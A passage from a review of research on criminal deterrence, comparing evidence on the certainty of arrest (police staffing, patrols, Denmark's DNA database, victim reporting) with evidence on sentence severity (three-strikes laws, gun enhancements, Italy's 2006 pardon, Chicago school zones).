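Levitt replied that his argument had never depended on the overall trend. In California, the covered crimes fell more than other crimes, and this gap differed from the gap in the rest of the country only after Proposition 8 passed. His reply is valid only if the two groups of crimes would otherwise have moved together, and there are reasons to doubt the comparison. Kessler and Piehl found that Proposition 8 also lengthened sentences for crimes that shared legal elements with the covered ones. If the comparison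 crimes included some of these, they also carried a heavier threat, and the estimate is too small. But if offenders switched from covered crimes to others, as Levitt's own work on arrests suggests, the estimate is too large. An analysis by the economist Steven Raphael supported Webster and colleagues. The reasoning behind the design is sound, but the 4 percent figure is weak evidence.

A researcher using this design also has to check that courts impose the extra time. Early studies of sentence enhancements for gun crimes generally found no clear deterrent effect, but the National Academies note that the sentences in those cases had not become longer.

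### Miscounted police

Researchers who study certainty also have to deal with errors in police counts. According to FBI figures, New York City had 37,240 officers in 2002, 28,614 in 2003 and 35,513 in 2004, but the department's internal records show 36,700 in 2003. *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2015) examines how common such errors are by comparing the FBI's figures with a separate Census Bureau survey for 242 cities from 1960 to 2010.

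The Census and FBI figures agree closely on the size of each city's police force but not on how it changes from year to year. When the Census figure rises by 10 percent, the FBI figure rises by only about 2 percent on average. Most researchers use yearly changes to avoid comparing cities as different as Newark and Omaha, but the actual size of a force changes slowly, so much of the recorded change is error.

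Miscounting police makes them look less effective than they are. Suppose a 10 percent larger force reduces crime by 5 percent, but only a fifth of the variation in recorded growth is real. A recorded increase of 10 percent then reflects an average real increase of 2 percent, which reduces crime by 1 percent. A researcher would conclude that police are only a fifth as effective as they are. Errors in counting crime, by contrast, can exaggerate deterrence.

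Chalfin and McCrary used both sources to correct for the mistakes. If the FBI's mistakes are unrelated to the Census Bureau's, only real changes tend to appear in both. In the example, when the Census figure rises by 10 percent, the FBI figure rises by 2 percent and crime falls by 1 percent. Dividing the fall in crime by the rise in the FBI figure gives the right answer, half a percent less crime for each additional percent of police. With the real data, Chalfin and McCrary concluded that earlier estimates based on yearly changes were four or five times too small.

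The correction fails if the two sources tend to contain the same errors. Chalfin and McCrary could check this against a third source for some years of their data, and one of their three tests suggested that the errors were related, though only slightly.

Their method also does not correct for reverse causation. In *The Effect of Police on Crime*, an earlier version of the paper, Chalfin and McCrary (2013) argued that yearly changes in police mostly reflect politics and budgets. Boston cut its force by 24 percent after losing property tax revenue in 1981. Detroit hired 1,245 officers under an affirmative action plan in 1977, then ran out of money and laid off more than 1,000 in 1979 and 1980. A budget crisis may coincide with a weak economy, which could itself affect crime, but controlling for the local economy and city budgets made little difference to their estimates. If some cities still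 hire police because they expect more crime, the true effect is larger than they estimated.

Even a correct estimate of this kind mixes deterrence with other effects. Additional officers also prevent some crimes by arresting people who would have committed them. They may also lead people to report more of the crimes that occur, which would hide part of the reduction.

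## What happens when detection becomes more likely

Chalfin and McCrary estimated in 2013 that a 10 percent larger police force reduces crime by about 5 percent, an elasticity of roughly −0.5, after correcting for errors in police counts. They weighted each crime by its estimated cost, so a murder counts for far more than a theft. They calculated that each additional dollar spent on police in 2010 was worth about $1.60 to society. They assumed that cities would use new officers as they use existing ones, and thought that better deployment could achieve more.

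This elasticity measures the response to police numbers, but the response to the chance of arrest could be larger. Suppose 10 percent more officers raise a burglar's chance of arrest by only 4 percent, because many of them direct traffic or do paperwork. If burglars then commit 5 percent fewer burglaries, the elasticity with respect to the chance of arrest is −1.25.

Crime has also risen after sudden losses of police. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Nagin recounts that robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud changed less. He finds such episodes most convincing as evidence about police when something unrelated to crime caused them. In Cincinnati in 2001, riots and a federal investigation followed the fatal police shooting of an unarmed Black man, and officers began making fewer arrests for minor offenses. The economist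 Lan Shi found a substantial increase in crime, but the riots may also have changed how residents behaved, so the increase is harder to attribute to policing.

### Guards after terrorist attacks

After a terrorist attack on the main Jewish center in Buenos Aires, the Argentine government placed police around the clock at 270 Jewish and Muslim institutions. It chose these places because of terrorism, not theft or robbery, so reverse causation was unlikely to distort a comparison with other places. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky used the deployment to measure the effect of police on ordinary crime. Another team studied the officers London deployed after the bombings of July 2005, mostly around underground stations. *Police Patrols and Crime* (Blanes i Vidal and Mastrobuoni, 2018) reports that both teams found an elasticity of crime with respect to police of about −0.35, meaning that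 a 10% increase in police reduced crime by about 3.5%.

Klick and Tabarrok found that crime fell in the area around the National Mall in Washington during terror alerts. The alert level rose four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Police presence reportedly rose by half, but this figure is anecdotal, so any elasticity based on it would be a rough guess.

Blanes i Vidal and Mastrobuoni accept that the guards in Buenos Aires and London deterred crime, but they doubt that ordinary patrols would do as much. The guards stayed in place for long periods, whereas an officer on patrol spends only a few minutes in a street. The guards were also posted at a time when everyone, including thieves, was unusually aware of the police.

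### Ordinary patrols in Essex

In October 2013, police in Essex, England, began sending extra patrols to places where burglars had just struck. Every Thursday, analysts drew a circle with a 200-meter radius around each home burgled in the previous week. For the next seven days, starting on Friday, officers were supposed to visit these circles whenever they could and stay for at least 15 minutes. The program ran for 19 months and covered about 6,000 circles.

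Officers carried GPS devices that recorded their position about every two minutes, so Blanes i Vidal and Mastrobuoni could measure how much patrolling each circle received. For comparison, they drew the same circles around burglaries from the nine months before the program began.

The program added about ten minutes of police presence a day, an increase of about a third, but crime did not fall. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an elasticity stronger than about −0.175, which is half the size of the one found after the terrorist attacks. The program had no detectable effect on burglary, on street crime or in the circles with the most crime. It also had no detectable effect in its first four weeks, when it added 24 minutes a day. This was not because officers came at the wrong hours, or because they hid a fall in crime by recording more of the crimes they saw.

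Blanes i Vidal and Mastrobuoni were left with two explanations, neither of which they could test directly. Thieves who saw a patrol car may have waited ten minutes until it left, or thieves may not have thought their risk had changed. The share of crimes that police solved did not rise, so thieves who judged their risk by how often police caught people had no reason to think it had increased. If the second explanation is right, the result is strong evidence against spreading patrols thinly but weak evidence about how offenders respond to a higher chance of arrest, since the patrols may not have raised it.

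### Concentrated patrols

Police can also concentrate on the few places where most crime occurs, known as hot spots. In Minneapolis, 3 percent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd ran a randomized experiment there that roughly doubled patrols at some hot spots, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. Nagin counts the experiment as a success, but Blanes i Vidal and Mastrobuoni point out that only vandalism and drunken behavior clearly fell. The experiment had no detectable effect on assault, theft or burglary. The criminologist Anthony Braga later reviewed nine evaluations of hot-spots policing, seven of which found significant reductions in crime.

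Cabrera, Cid and Veneri (2026), in *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies*, studied a much heavier deployment in Montevideo, Uruguay. Starting in 2016, groups of two or three officers patrolled selected streets on foot, supported by motorcycles and a supervisor in a car. The authorities had changed the list of streets ten times by the end of 2018. Cabrera and colleagues divided the city into squares and compared those that entered the program with those that stayed out, from four weeks before each change to four weeks after it. As in the Essex study, they used GPS records to count the minutes when at least one officer was present.

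| | Essex | Montevideo |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each area | 0.13 square kilometers | 0.04 square kilometers |
| Police presence beforehand | 34 minutes a day | 228 minutes a day |
| Added presence | 10 minutes a day | 109 minutes a day |
| Relative increase | About a third | 48% |
| Change in crime | None detected | 23% fewer robberies |
| Elasticity | Between zero and −0.175, if police reduce crime at all | −0.47 |

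The relative increases were fairly similar, but Montevideo added almost eleven times as many patrol minutes to areas a third of the size. A robber there could not easily wait for the officers to leave. This supports many criminologists' view that patrols work only when police concentrate them.

Other differences may matter. Montevideo's officers received extra pay and closer supervision, and they were trying to prevent robbery, which often happens in public. The authorities also chose which streets to patrol. If they picked streets where robbery was temporarily high, some of the decline would have happened anyway. However, in the four weeks before the patrols arrived, the trend in robberies there was no different from the trend elsewhere. Cabrera and colleagues could not tell how much of the reduction came from deterrence and how much from arresting active robbers.

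### Standing guard and making arrests

Nagin distinguishes two ways in which police deter crime. As "apprehension agents", they catch people who have already committed a crime, which makes others fear being caught. As "sentinels", they deter by being present, since few people will rob a shop with an officer standing outside. Nagin thinks most of the deterrence from policing comes from sentinels. Studies found that responding faster to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests, probably because most victims call long after the offender has left. The events in Denmark in 1944 also fit his view, since visible police do more to prevent robbery than fraud.

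A sentinel's success does not appear in arrest statistics. If an officer outside a jewelry shop prevents every robbery, there are no arrests, although anyone who tried to rob the shop would almost certainly have been caught. The number of arrests per reported crime, a common measure of certainty, therefore leaves out the risk of arrest for crimes that people decided not to commit.

A change in New York City's policing tested whether officers need to do more than be present to deter crime. From 2006 to 2011, officers there stopped pedestrians about 547,000 times a year, often frisking them for weapons. City leaders defended the practice as a deterrent. In 2012, a reform that came out of a federal lawsuit reduced stops by 95 percent. Tebes and Fagan (2022), in *Stopped by the Police*, compared neighborhoods that had similar crime rates but very different numbers of stops before the reform.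 Stops fell twice as much in the neighborhoods that had had more of them, but serious crime did not rise there relative to the others over the next five years. Their estimates rule out an increase of more than 1.5 percent in felonies and violent misdemeanors.

Before the reform, the city had also sent more patrol officers to some neighborhoods. Stops and the number of officers making them each rose by about 35 percent, and by the third year felonies and violent misdemeanors had fallen by 8 percent. Tebes and Fagan concluded that the presence of officers deters serious crime, but stopping more people does not.

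Fewer than 6 percent of the stops led to an arrest, and only one in 770 turned up an illegal gun. The stops therefore added little to the risk of being caught with a gun, so the result does not show that offenders ignore a real increase in the chance of arrest. The stops also did harm. Tebes and Fagan estimated that the reform prevented about 660 students a year from dropping out of high school.

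### Denmark's DNA database

Patrols make arrest more likely, but officers on patrol can also physically stop a crime. To learn whether people respond to the chance of being caught later, researchers need a policy that helps the police only after a crime, such as a DNA database. A burglar whose DNA is on file can enter a house as easily as before, but the police are more likely to identify him if he leaves DNA behind.

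Denmark expanded its DNA database in May 2005. Until then, police could register only suspects in the most serious crimes, and only if the DNA profile was essential to the investigation. After the change, they could register anyone charged with an offense with a maximum sentence of at least 18 months, which included burglary and simple assault. The share of charged men who were registered rose from 4 percent in May to almost 40 percent in October, after a delay caused by officers' summer vacations.

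In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø studied 66,911 charges against men aged 18 to 30. They compared men charged in the two years before the reform in the summer of 2005 with men charged in the two years after, allowing for existing trends. The exact date of a charge was largely a matter of luck, so the two groups should have been about equally likely to offend again. Reconvictions for new crimes within a year fell by about 2.3 percentage points overall. This figure understates the effect on the men who were registered, because many of those charged after the reform still avoided registration. Dividing it by the 35-point increase in registration gives a 6.5-point reduction for each man registered, or 42 percent of the earlier rate of 15.3 percent.

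This figure combines two opposite effects. If registration deters men from committing crimes, reconvictions fall. But the database also helps police solve the crimes that registered men still commit, which raises reconvictions and hides some of the deterrence. Anker and colleagues separated the two effects using the time laboratories need to analyze DNA, usually up to four weeks. When police charged someone within three weeks of a crime, a database match could not have led them to him. The chance of a conviction based on one of these fast charges fell by 43 percent in the first year, which only deterrence could explain. Slower charges, which a match could have helped bring about, did not clearly fall. Anker and colleagues used the difference to work out how many additional crimes the database had helped solve.

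They then calculated the elasticity of crime with respect to detection over three years:

- Without registration, each man would have committed an estimated 1.63 crimes. Registration prevented 0.52 of them, a reduction of 32 percent.
- The database led to an additional 0.077 detected crimes per man, which is 4.7 percent of 1.63. Since police already solved about 40 percent of crimes, this amounts to a 12 percent increase in the chance of detection.
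- Dividing 32 by 12 gives an elasticity of about −2.7.

The exact elasticity depends on the method. Dividing the additional detections by the 1.11 crimes that each registered man still committed gives a 17 percent rise in the chance of detection and an elasticity of about −1.8. The calculation also uses the actual change in risk, whereas the men responded to the change they perceived. Police had taken a sample from them in person, and the men may have overestimated what a database can do. If they thought their risk had risen by 30 percent, the elasticity with respect to perceived risk was only about −1.

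Even so, this is the best evidence that the prospect of later arrest deters crime. Registration did not lengthen anyone's sentence, and the share of charges that led to a conviction did not change when the reform took effect. Time in prison does not explain the result, since adjusting for it made the estimated reduction larger. The study also qualifies Nagin's view that sentinels provide most of the deterrence from policing. He wrote when there was little evidence that arrests deter anyone, and the Danish men responded strongly to the risk of arrest with no sentinel present.

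How long the effect lasts is less clear. The chance of any reconviction was 42 percent lower over one year, 25 percent lower over two years and about 13 percent lower over three. The registered men may have learned that the database was less of a threat than they feared. But unregistered men who committed new crimes were increasingly likely to enter the database themselves, which would narrow the gap between the groups even if the effect on each man lasted. The results also come from young men who had already been charged with a crime, and Anker and colleagues caution against applying them to the whole population.

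### Victims who stop calling the police

Police learn of many crimes from victims, so the chance of arrest falls when they stop reporting. In 2008 the United States introduced Secure Communities, a program that sent the fingerprints of everyone booked into a local jail to the immigration authorities. The government wanted to reduce crime by finding and deporting unauthorized immigrants who had been arrested. Many Hispanic residents, including citizens with immigrant relatives, became afraid of any contact with the police.

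*Community Engagement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst, 2024) uses differences in when counties joined the program to measure its effects. It relies on a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they told the police. Police records would have been misleading, because a fall in reporting can hide a rise in crime. After a county joined, the share of Hispanic victims who reported crimes fell by about 30 percent, from a starting level of 33 percent. The share of Hispanic residents who were victims of a crime in a given month rose by 16 percent. The number of crimes reported to the police did not clearly change.

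Two findings suggest that offenders took advantage of victims who were afraid to call the police. Crime rose most in the groups of counties where reporting fell most. The Hispanic share of those arrested also fell, though it should have risen if the program had increased crime in another way, for example by putting immigrants out of work and driving some of them to steal.

A 2026 version of *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that a 10 percent decline in reporting increases offending by 7.9 percent. The 2024 draft estimated about 5 percent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If police could solve only crimes that victims report, a 10 percent decline in reporting would also reduce the chance of arrest by 10 percent, and the elasticity of offending with respect to the chance of arrest would be about −0.8. This is much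 smaller in magnitude than the Danish estimate. One possible reason is that the Danish men knew that police had their DNA, while American offenders could only guess which victims would not report the crime.

Aggressive enforcement can reduce the chance of arrest if it makes people less willing to call the police. Ang, Bencsik and colleagues found more gunshots but fewer emergency calls in 13 large American cities after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020 (*Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*). Their comparison does not show that the drop in calls caused any of the shootings. Laws that require police to make an arrest whenever someone reports domestic violence may have a similar effect. According to EconoFact, a website that explains economic research, these laws seem to have increased killings by intimate partners, possibly because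 victims became less willing to call. Such a law makes arrest more likely after a call, but if calls fall by enough, the chance of arrest for each assault goes down.

### Why arrest may matter more than the sentence

Beccaria wrote about the certainty of punishment, but the studies of police, DNA and victims all measure changes in detection or arrest. Nagin argues that the evidence supports a narrower claim, that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the legal consequences. The research on policing cannot show whether crime would also fall if courts convicted more of the people they tried or imprisoned more of those they convicted. It therefore doesn't support mandatory prison sentences, even though these make prison more certain after a conviction.

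Arrest can deter more than the later stages do because it brings losses that do not depend on the sentence. An arrested person can lose standing with employers, friends and family. The criminologists Kirk Williams and Richard Hawkins called the deterrent effect of this social loss "fear of arrest", and Nagin thinks the loss may far exceed the legal penalty. A thief who is caught also has to return the loot, which Mungan and Klick used to explain why even a risk-neutral thief may respond more to certainty than to severity.

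Suppose a burglar steals goods worth $1,000. If police arrest him, he loses the goods and a job worth $3,000 to him, and he can expect a sentence as bad as losing another $2,000. The sentence is only a third of his total loss of $6,000, so raising the chance of arrest by 10 percent adds as much to his expected loss as making the sentence 30 percent heavier.

Some evidence suggests that lost standing matters. If it does, people with more to lose should respond more strongly to the risk of arrest. In Denmark, registration reduced reconvictions within a year by 71 percent among men facing their first charge, compared with 30 percent among men with earlier charges. But men facing a first charge may also have been less committed to crime. In percentage points, the reduction was larger among men with earlier charges (6.8 against 4.8), because many more of them would have offended again without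 registration.

The evidence that the forfeited gain matters is weaker. If it were the main reason why arrest deters, theft should respond to police more than violence does. Chalfin and McCrary's later estimates, which Anker and colleagues cite, suggest that it doesn't. Murder, which seldom leaves the offender with anything to give back, had an elasticity of −0.67, compared with −0.56 for robbery and only −0.23 for burglary. In Denmark, property crime did respond more to detection than violent crime did, with an elasticity of −3.2 compared with −2.7. But Anker and colleagues could not establish that the database had helped police solve more property crimes, so the −3.2 is very uncertain.

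Punishment is still necessary, even though people who are caught may also lose their loot and the good opinion of relatives and employers. Relatives and employers might care much less about an arrest if arrests never led to punishment, and someone who commits an assault has no loot to lose. Nagin stresses that the prospect of being caught deters people only if something unpleasant follows, though he thinks it need not be harsh.

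## What happens when penalties become heavier

Punishment must be unpleasant to deter anyone, but making it more unpleasant does not necessarily deter more people. According to Nagin, American crime policy has been based for more than four decades on the belief that long prison sentences are an effective deterrent. Most studies of heavier penalties have found small effects or none. The main exception comes from a mass pardon in Italy, under which released prisoners faced extra time if they reoffended.

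### Twenty-five years for a third felony

Under California's 1994 three-strikes law, a third strike could be a minor felony and still bring a sentence of 25 years to life, of which the offender had to serve at least 20 years. Nagin reports that Helland and Tabarrok found about 20 percent fewer arrests among people with two strikes than among those who had narrowly avoided a second strike.

To check that the groups were comparable, Helland and Tabarrok sorted prisoners released in Illinois and New York into the same groups. Neither state had a three-strikes law, so a difference in arrest rates there would have come from the people in the groups, not from the threat of a heavier sentence. The groups had similar arrest rates in both states. In Texas, which had a law like California's, the two-strike group again had fewer arrests.

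The effect is small for such a large increase in punishment. The law roughly quadrupled the expected prison term for the next felony, from about 64 months to 22 years. Roodman repeated the analysis for California alone and found 15 percent fewer arrests, an elasticity of −0.12. If that elasticity applied generally, reducing crime by 10 percent would require making sentences almost two and a half times as long.

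Helland and Tabarrok concluded that such long terms probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented. By 2010, the extra years served under third-strike sentences were costing California about $300 million a year. If the elasticity of crime with respect to police is −0.35, as the studies in Buenos Aires and London found, spending that money on police would have prevented about 19,000 crimes a year.

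Even the small effect may not be deterrence. The two-strike group had fewer arrests to begin with, and Roodman also split the later arrests by type of crime. The two-strike group had 31 percent fewer drug arrests, but only 0.3 percent fewer arrests for the serious violent and property crimes that the FBI tracks. The second estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could be nearly 20 percent. Still, Roodman could not see why the threat of 25 years would deter people from dealing drugs but not from the thefts that sometimes pay for them. He thought a simpler explanation was that the two-strike group had always been less involved with drugs, since its members also had fewer drug arrests before the comparison began. If some dealers did quit, others probably took their place.

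Researchers who compared 188 large American cities from 1980 to 2000 likewise found no significant reduction in crime in states that passed three-strikes laws.

### Longer sentences for gun crimes

In Richmond, Virginia, Project Exile sent gun cases against defendants with felony records to federal court, where the penalties were much heavier than under Virginia law. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared homicide arrests of adults with those of juveniles, whom the program should hardly have affected because it targeted convicted felons. They also compared gun homicides in Richmond with those in cities where homicide had previously followed a similar trend. They found no deterrent effect in either comparison.

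The economist David Abrams studied laws in many states that add prison time for using a gun in a crime. Like Kessler and Levitt in their study of Proposition 8, he looked for a drop in crime before anyone began serving the extra time. He estimated that gun robberies were about 18 percent lower three years after such a law took effect, and put the elasticity at about −0.1.

Roodman doubted this result too. Abrams had tested the effects of two kinds of law, the gun laws and mandatory minimum sentences, on two crimes, robbery and assault. Only one of the four combinations showed a clear effect, and that may have been chance. The police data also had many gaps, since a zero could mean either that no gun robberies had occurred or that the police had not reported any. Roodman filled these gaps by a different method and raised the share of the population covered from 40 to 80 percent. Gun robberies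 then no longer fell clearly faster after a law passed than before, and in some versions they appeared to rise.

Roodman's larger review, *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (2017), covers eight studies that he could reanalyze. He found significant problems in seven and changed his interpretation of four. His best estimate is that additional imprisonment in the United States has no net effect on crime when deterrence is combined with the other effects of prison. He thinks prison prevents crimes while people are inside but leads them to commit enough additional crimes after release to cancel the benefit. For deterrence alone, he considers an elasticity of −0.1 the most favorable reading of the American evidence, and zero more likely.

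### Adult courts, drunk driving and the death penalty

The young men in Hjalmarsson's survey, who expected only a slightly higher risk of jail once adult courts had jurisdiction over them, also reported crimes they had committed. Their answers include crimes that never led to an arrest, unlike the Florida records in which Lee and McCrary found only a small drop at 18. Of the crimes in the survey, only theft of $50 or less fell noticeably at the age of majority, and that drop could have been due to chance.

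The economist Benjamin Hansen found a clearer response among drunk drivers in Washington State, where penalties jump at blood alcohol levels of 0.08 and 0.15 percent. A driver who tests at 0.081 is much like one who tests at 0.079 but faces heavier penalties. Drivers just above the lower threshold were about 17 percent less likely to drive drunk again than those just below it. At the higher threshold, the difference was about 9 percent. These drivers had been punished themselves, so the study measures specific deterrence, not how the public responds when a legislature announces a heavier penalty.

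In 1982, the sociologist H. Laurence Ross reviewed drunk-driving laws in several countries. Finland had raised its maximum sentence from two to four years in 1950, and to eight years for fatal accidents in 1957, but accidents did not obviously fall after either change. Ross suggested that severity matters less when the chance of punishment is low. He also thought that police and courts avoid applying penalties they consider extreme, much as Becker had said of juries.

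In 2012 a National Research Council committee chaired by Nagin reviewed research on the death penalty, the most severe sanction. It concluded that the existing studies could not show whether capital punishment increases homicide, reduces it or has no effect, and advised against using them to guide policy. One difficulty is that the alternative to execution is usually a very long prison term, so researchers have to isolate how much the threat of execution adds to the threat of prison. They also do not know how likely potential murderers think execution is. By 2013, American states had executed only 16 percent of the people sentenced to death since 1973, and Illinois had executed 3 percent.

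### Italy's conditional pardon

On August 1, 2006, Italy released about 22,000 people, more than a third of its prisoners, to relieve overcrowding. The pardon suspended the last three years of most sentences, so those with less than three years left went free. But if a released prisoner committed another crime within five years and was sentenced to more than two years for it, he also had to serve the suspended time.

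This condition gave similar people different penalties for the same future crime. Suppose two men each received a three-year sentence, but one entered prison a year before the pardon and the other two years before. The first man left with two years suspended and the second with one. If each then committed a crime that carried three years, the first would serve five years and the second four, only because their earlier sentences had begun at different times.

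Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova followed the released prisoners for seven months, and about 11.5 percent returned to prison in that time. Each additional month of suspended time reduced the chance of returning by 0.16 percentage points. The first man in the example was therefore about 1.9 percentage points less likely to return than the second. Drago and his colleagues calculated an elasticity of −0.74, about six times as large as the estimate for California.

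The man with more time suspended may instead have behaved better because he had spent less time in an overcrowded prison, if prison makes people more likely to offend. Roodman considered this but thought deterrence was probably the main cause. Italy's prisons filled up again within a couple of years, and crime then settled below its level before the pardon. The released prisoners were therefore probably less active criminals than the people who replaced them in prison, even though they had spent more time there. This makes it less likely that prison had greatly increased their offending.

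The Italian threat was also unusually personal. Each prisoner could know exactly how much time he would have to serve if he offended again, whereas someone in California might never have heard that sentences for gun crimes had become longer. The result is good evidence that people can respond to a longer sentence, but weak evidence that they will respond to an ordinary change in the law.

### Diminishing returns to long sentences

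Most of this evidence, though not the Italian study, leads Nagin to conclude that each additional year in prison deters less than the one before. He draws two curves relating crime to sentence length, and thinks the one that falls steeply and then flattens is more realistic than the straight line.

The measured elasticities support him. In the earlier example, a sixth year makes a five-year sentence 20 percent longer. On the straight line, the extra year reduces crime from 60 to 52, or 13 percent, an elasticity of about −0.67. On the bent curve, it reduces crime only to 59, an elasticity of about −0.08. Even before Roodman's corrections, the studies of three strikes and gun laws found elasticities of only about −0.1.

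For the steep part of the curve, Nagin relies on an experiment in which David Weisburd, Tomer Einat and Matt Kowalski randomly assigned people who had not paid court-ordered fines to different methods of enforcement. An imminent threat of jail made people much more likely to pay, even though the jail time would have been short. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells".

This part of the argument is weaker. Paying an overdue fine is different from giving up burglary, and people in the experiment were very likely to go to jail if they did not pay. The threat may have worked because it was certain, as Nagin himself points out, and not because the first days in jail deter more than later ones. The Italian result suggests that added time can still matter for sentences of a few years, at least when offenders know about it. There is better evidence that lengthening already long sentences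 adds little deterrence. One likely reason is that many people give little weight to years far in the future.

### The case for severity

Some researchers think the evidence against severity as a deterrent comes from a statistical mistake. Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, argue that offenders respond to the expected punishment, which is the chance of arrest multiplied by the chance of conviction after arrest and by the length of the sentence. If these are 40 percent, 50 percent and 10 years, the expected punishment is two years in prison per crime, and if any of them is zero, the expected punishment is zero.

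Many studies estimate separate effects for the certainty and severity of punishment and add them together. This assumes that an extra year in prison deters as many crimes where police catch 1 percent of offenders as where they catch 90 percent. Mendes and McDonald reviewed 39 analyses from 33 studies and found that 28 fit their argument that certainty and severity should be multiplied. Analyses that multiplied them usually found an effect of severity, while those that added them seldom did.

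Lengthening a sentence should have more effect when the sentence is likelier to follow the crime, and arrests would deter much less if nobody ever went to prison. But neither point shows that lengthening an already long sentence deters many people. If offenders consider ten years only slightly worse than five, doubling a five-year sentence adds little to the expected punishment as they see it.

Multiplying the parts can also create a false appearance of deterrence. Mendes and McDonald show that the product simplifies to the total time served divided by the number of offenses, and they propose comparing crime rates with this ratio. The number of recorded crimes then affects both sides of the comparison, as in the example of the two towns, so differences in record-keeping alone could make long sentences seem to deter burglars.

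More recent studies largely avoid the choice between adding and multiplying. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who faced very different sentences but had roughly the same chance of being caught, and found only a small difference in crime.

*Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* suggests that the greater effect of certainty could also be a statistical artifact. It quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years. The paper argues that governments can ignore attitudes to risk because they make policy for populations, not individuals. But a crime rate is the sum of individual decisions. If most offenders regard ten years as less than ten times as bad as one year, crime will be higher under the policy with the rarer, longer sentence.

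### Heavier penalties at different levels of detection

A study in Chicago tested directly whether the effect of a heavier penalty depends on the chance of being caught. Gonzalez, Jabri and Komisarow (2020), in *When Does Crime Respond to Punishment?*, begin with a version of Becker's model. A person stays law-abiding if

U(Y₀) > pU(−f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y₀ is what he could earn honestly and p is now the probability of detection. In this version, an offender who is caught loses Y, his profit from the crime, as well as suffering the punishment f. For a risk-neutral person with no honest income, the condition becomes

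p > Y / (Y + f).

Suppose a crime pays $1,000 if undetected and brings a $1,000 penalty if detected. Someone weighing the crime abstains if the chance of detection is above one half. Doubling the penalty lowers this threshold to one third, so it changes the decision only if the chance of detection is between one third and one half.

| Chance of detection | Expected gain with a $1,000 penalty | Expected gain with a $2,000 penalty | Decision |
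|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$900 | +$850 | Offends either way |
| 40% | +$200 | −$200 | Stops offending |
| 80% | −$600 | −$1,400 | Abstains either way |

If the chance of being caught is 5 percent, the larger penalty costs the offender only another $50 on average, too little to make the crime unprofitable. If the chance is 80 percent, the smaller penalty already deters him.

Doubling a fine can matter only within a narrow range of detection probabilities, and that range can be low. Gonzalez and colleagues estimated the range for drug possession in Illinois from street prices and typical fines. For 10 grams of marijuana, worth $140 and carrying a fine of about $100, doubling the fine matters if the chance of detection is between 41 and 58 percent. For 15 grams of cocaine, worth about $1,400 and carrying a fine of about $12,500, the range is only 5 to 10 percent.

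The calculation applies to doubling a penalty for one kind of offender. Even at a 5 percent chance of detection, a penalty above $19,000 would deter the person in the example, as Dhami and al-Nowaihi's proof implies. People also gain different amounts from crime. Doubling the penalty from $1,000 deters people who would gain between about $53 and $105 if the chance of detection is 5 percent, and those who would gain between $4,000 and $8,000 if it is 80 percent. How much crime falls therefore depends on how many people have gains in those ranges, which cannot be determined from the model.

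Until 2018, Illinois punished drug crimes more severely near schools, raising the offense by one felony class if it occurred within 1,000 feet of one. In Chicago, the chance of detection depended on Safe Passage, a program that paid local adults to watch the streets as students walked to and from school. These adults wore neon vests, carried phones or radios to report crimes, and stood on set routes for two to three hours every morning and afternoon. The program grew from 26 high schools in 2010 to about 145 schools by 2017.

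Gonzalez and colleagues treated detection as likely on the blocks along these routes, intermediate on the blocks next to a route, where a monitor could often see in, and unlikely on blocks farther away. Each group included blocks inside and just outside the 1,000-foot zones. The researchers counted drug crimes reported in the daytime on school days over 11 school years.

The harsher school-zone law had no detectable effect on drug crime across all blocks combined, or on unmonitored blocks alone. But on blocks next to a monitored route, it reduced drug crime by an additional 0.14 crimes per block per year, which the researchers describe as a 71 percent fall. The difference disappeared at night, on weekends and on school holidays, when no monitors were present. Violent and property crimes, which the law did not cover, showed no such pattern.

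The 71 percent figure probably overstates the effect. It divides the reduction by the average for all the blocks in the study, 0.197 crimes a year, rather than by the number on the intermediate blocks. When Gonzalez and colleagues used a model that estimates proportional changes, the reduction was about 18 percent. The effect was also smaller and no longer statistically clear when they compared only blocks within 500 feet of a zone's edge. In 2018, Illinois shrank the zones from 1,000 to 500 feet, and the results from that change were consistent with the effect but weak. The published article, Gonzalez, Jabri and Komisarow (2025), reaches the same conclusion, but its abstract gives no percentage.

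The evidence is even weaker that severity stops mattering when detection is likely. On the monitored blocks, the estimated additional effect of the harsher law was close to zero, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could have been as large as on the intermediate blocks. The study supports the claim that a heavier penalty does little when detection is unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the same is true when detection is likely.

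Drug dealers may also have moved. In other research on Safe Passage, Gonzalez and Komisarow found that total crime fell by about 29 percent on monitored blocks, and that only drug offenses seemed to shift to neighboring blocks. In the model of proportional changes, drug crime on the blocks next to a route rose by about 19 percent outside the school zones and hardly changed inside them. Dealers who left the monitored streets may have chosen the nearby blocks with lighter penalties. If so, the harsher law affected where they sold drugs more than whether they sold them. This explanation is uncertain because the rise does not appear in the main model.

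Police behavior is a further complication. Drug crimes rarely have a victim who reports them, so the recorded number depends heavily on where officers look. Soliman (2022), in *Crime and (a Preference for) Punishment*, found that drug arrests fell by 13 percent in parts of a city where the penalties for selling drugs had become lighter. If the heavier penalties had deterred many dealers, arrests should have risen once the penalties were reduced. Officers may have put less effort into cases that would bring lighter sentences. If Chicago's police likewise worked harder inside the school zones, they would have recorded more of the crimes there, and the true deterrent effect would be larger than the estimate.

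The model also contradicts Mendes and McDonald's claim that certainty is worthless without severity. An offender who is caught loses his profit even if f is zero, so a high enough chance of detection can deter him without further punishment. In the Chicago study's main model, drug crime fell on monitored blocks outside the school zones, where the penalties were lighter. Many offenses there were still felonies, so the results do not show what detection would achieve with no punishment.

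## Delay, discounting and present bias

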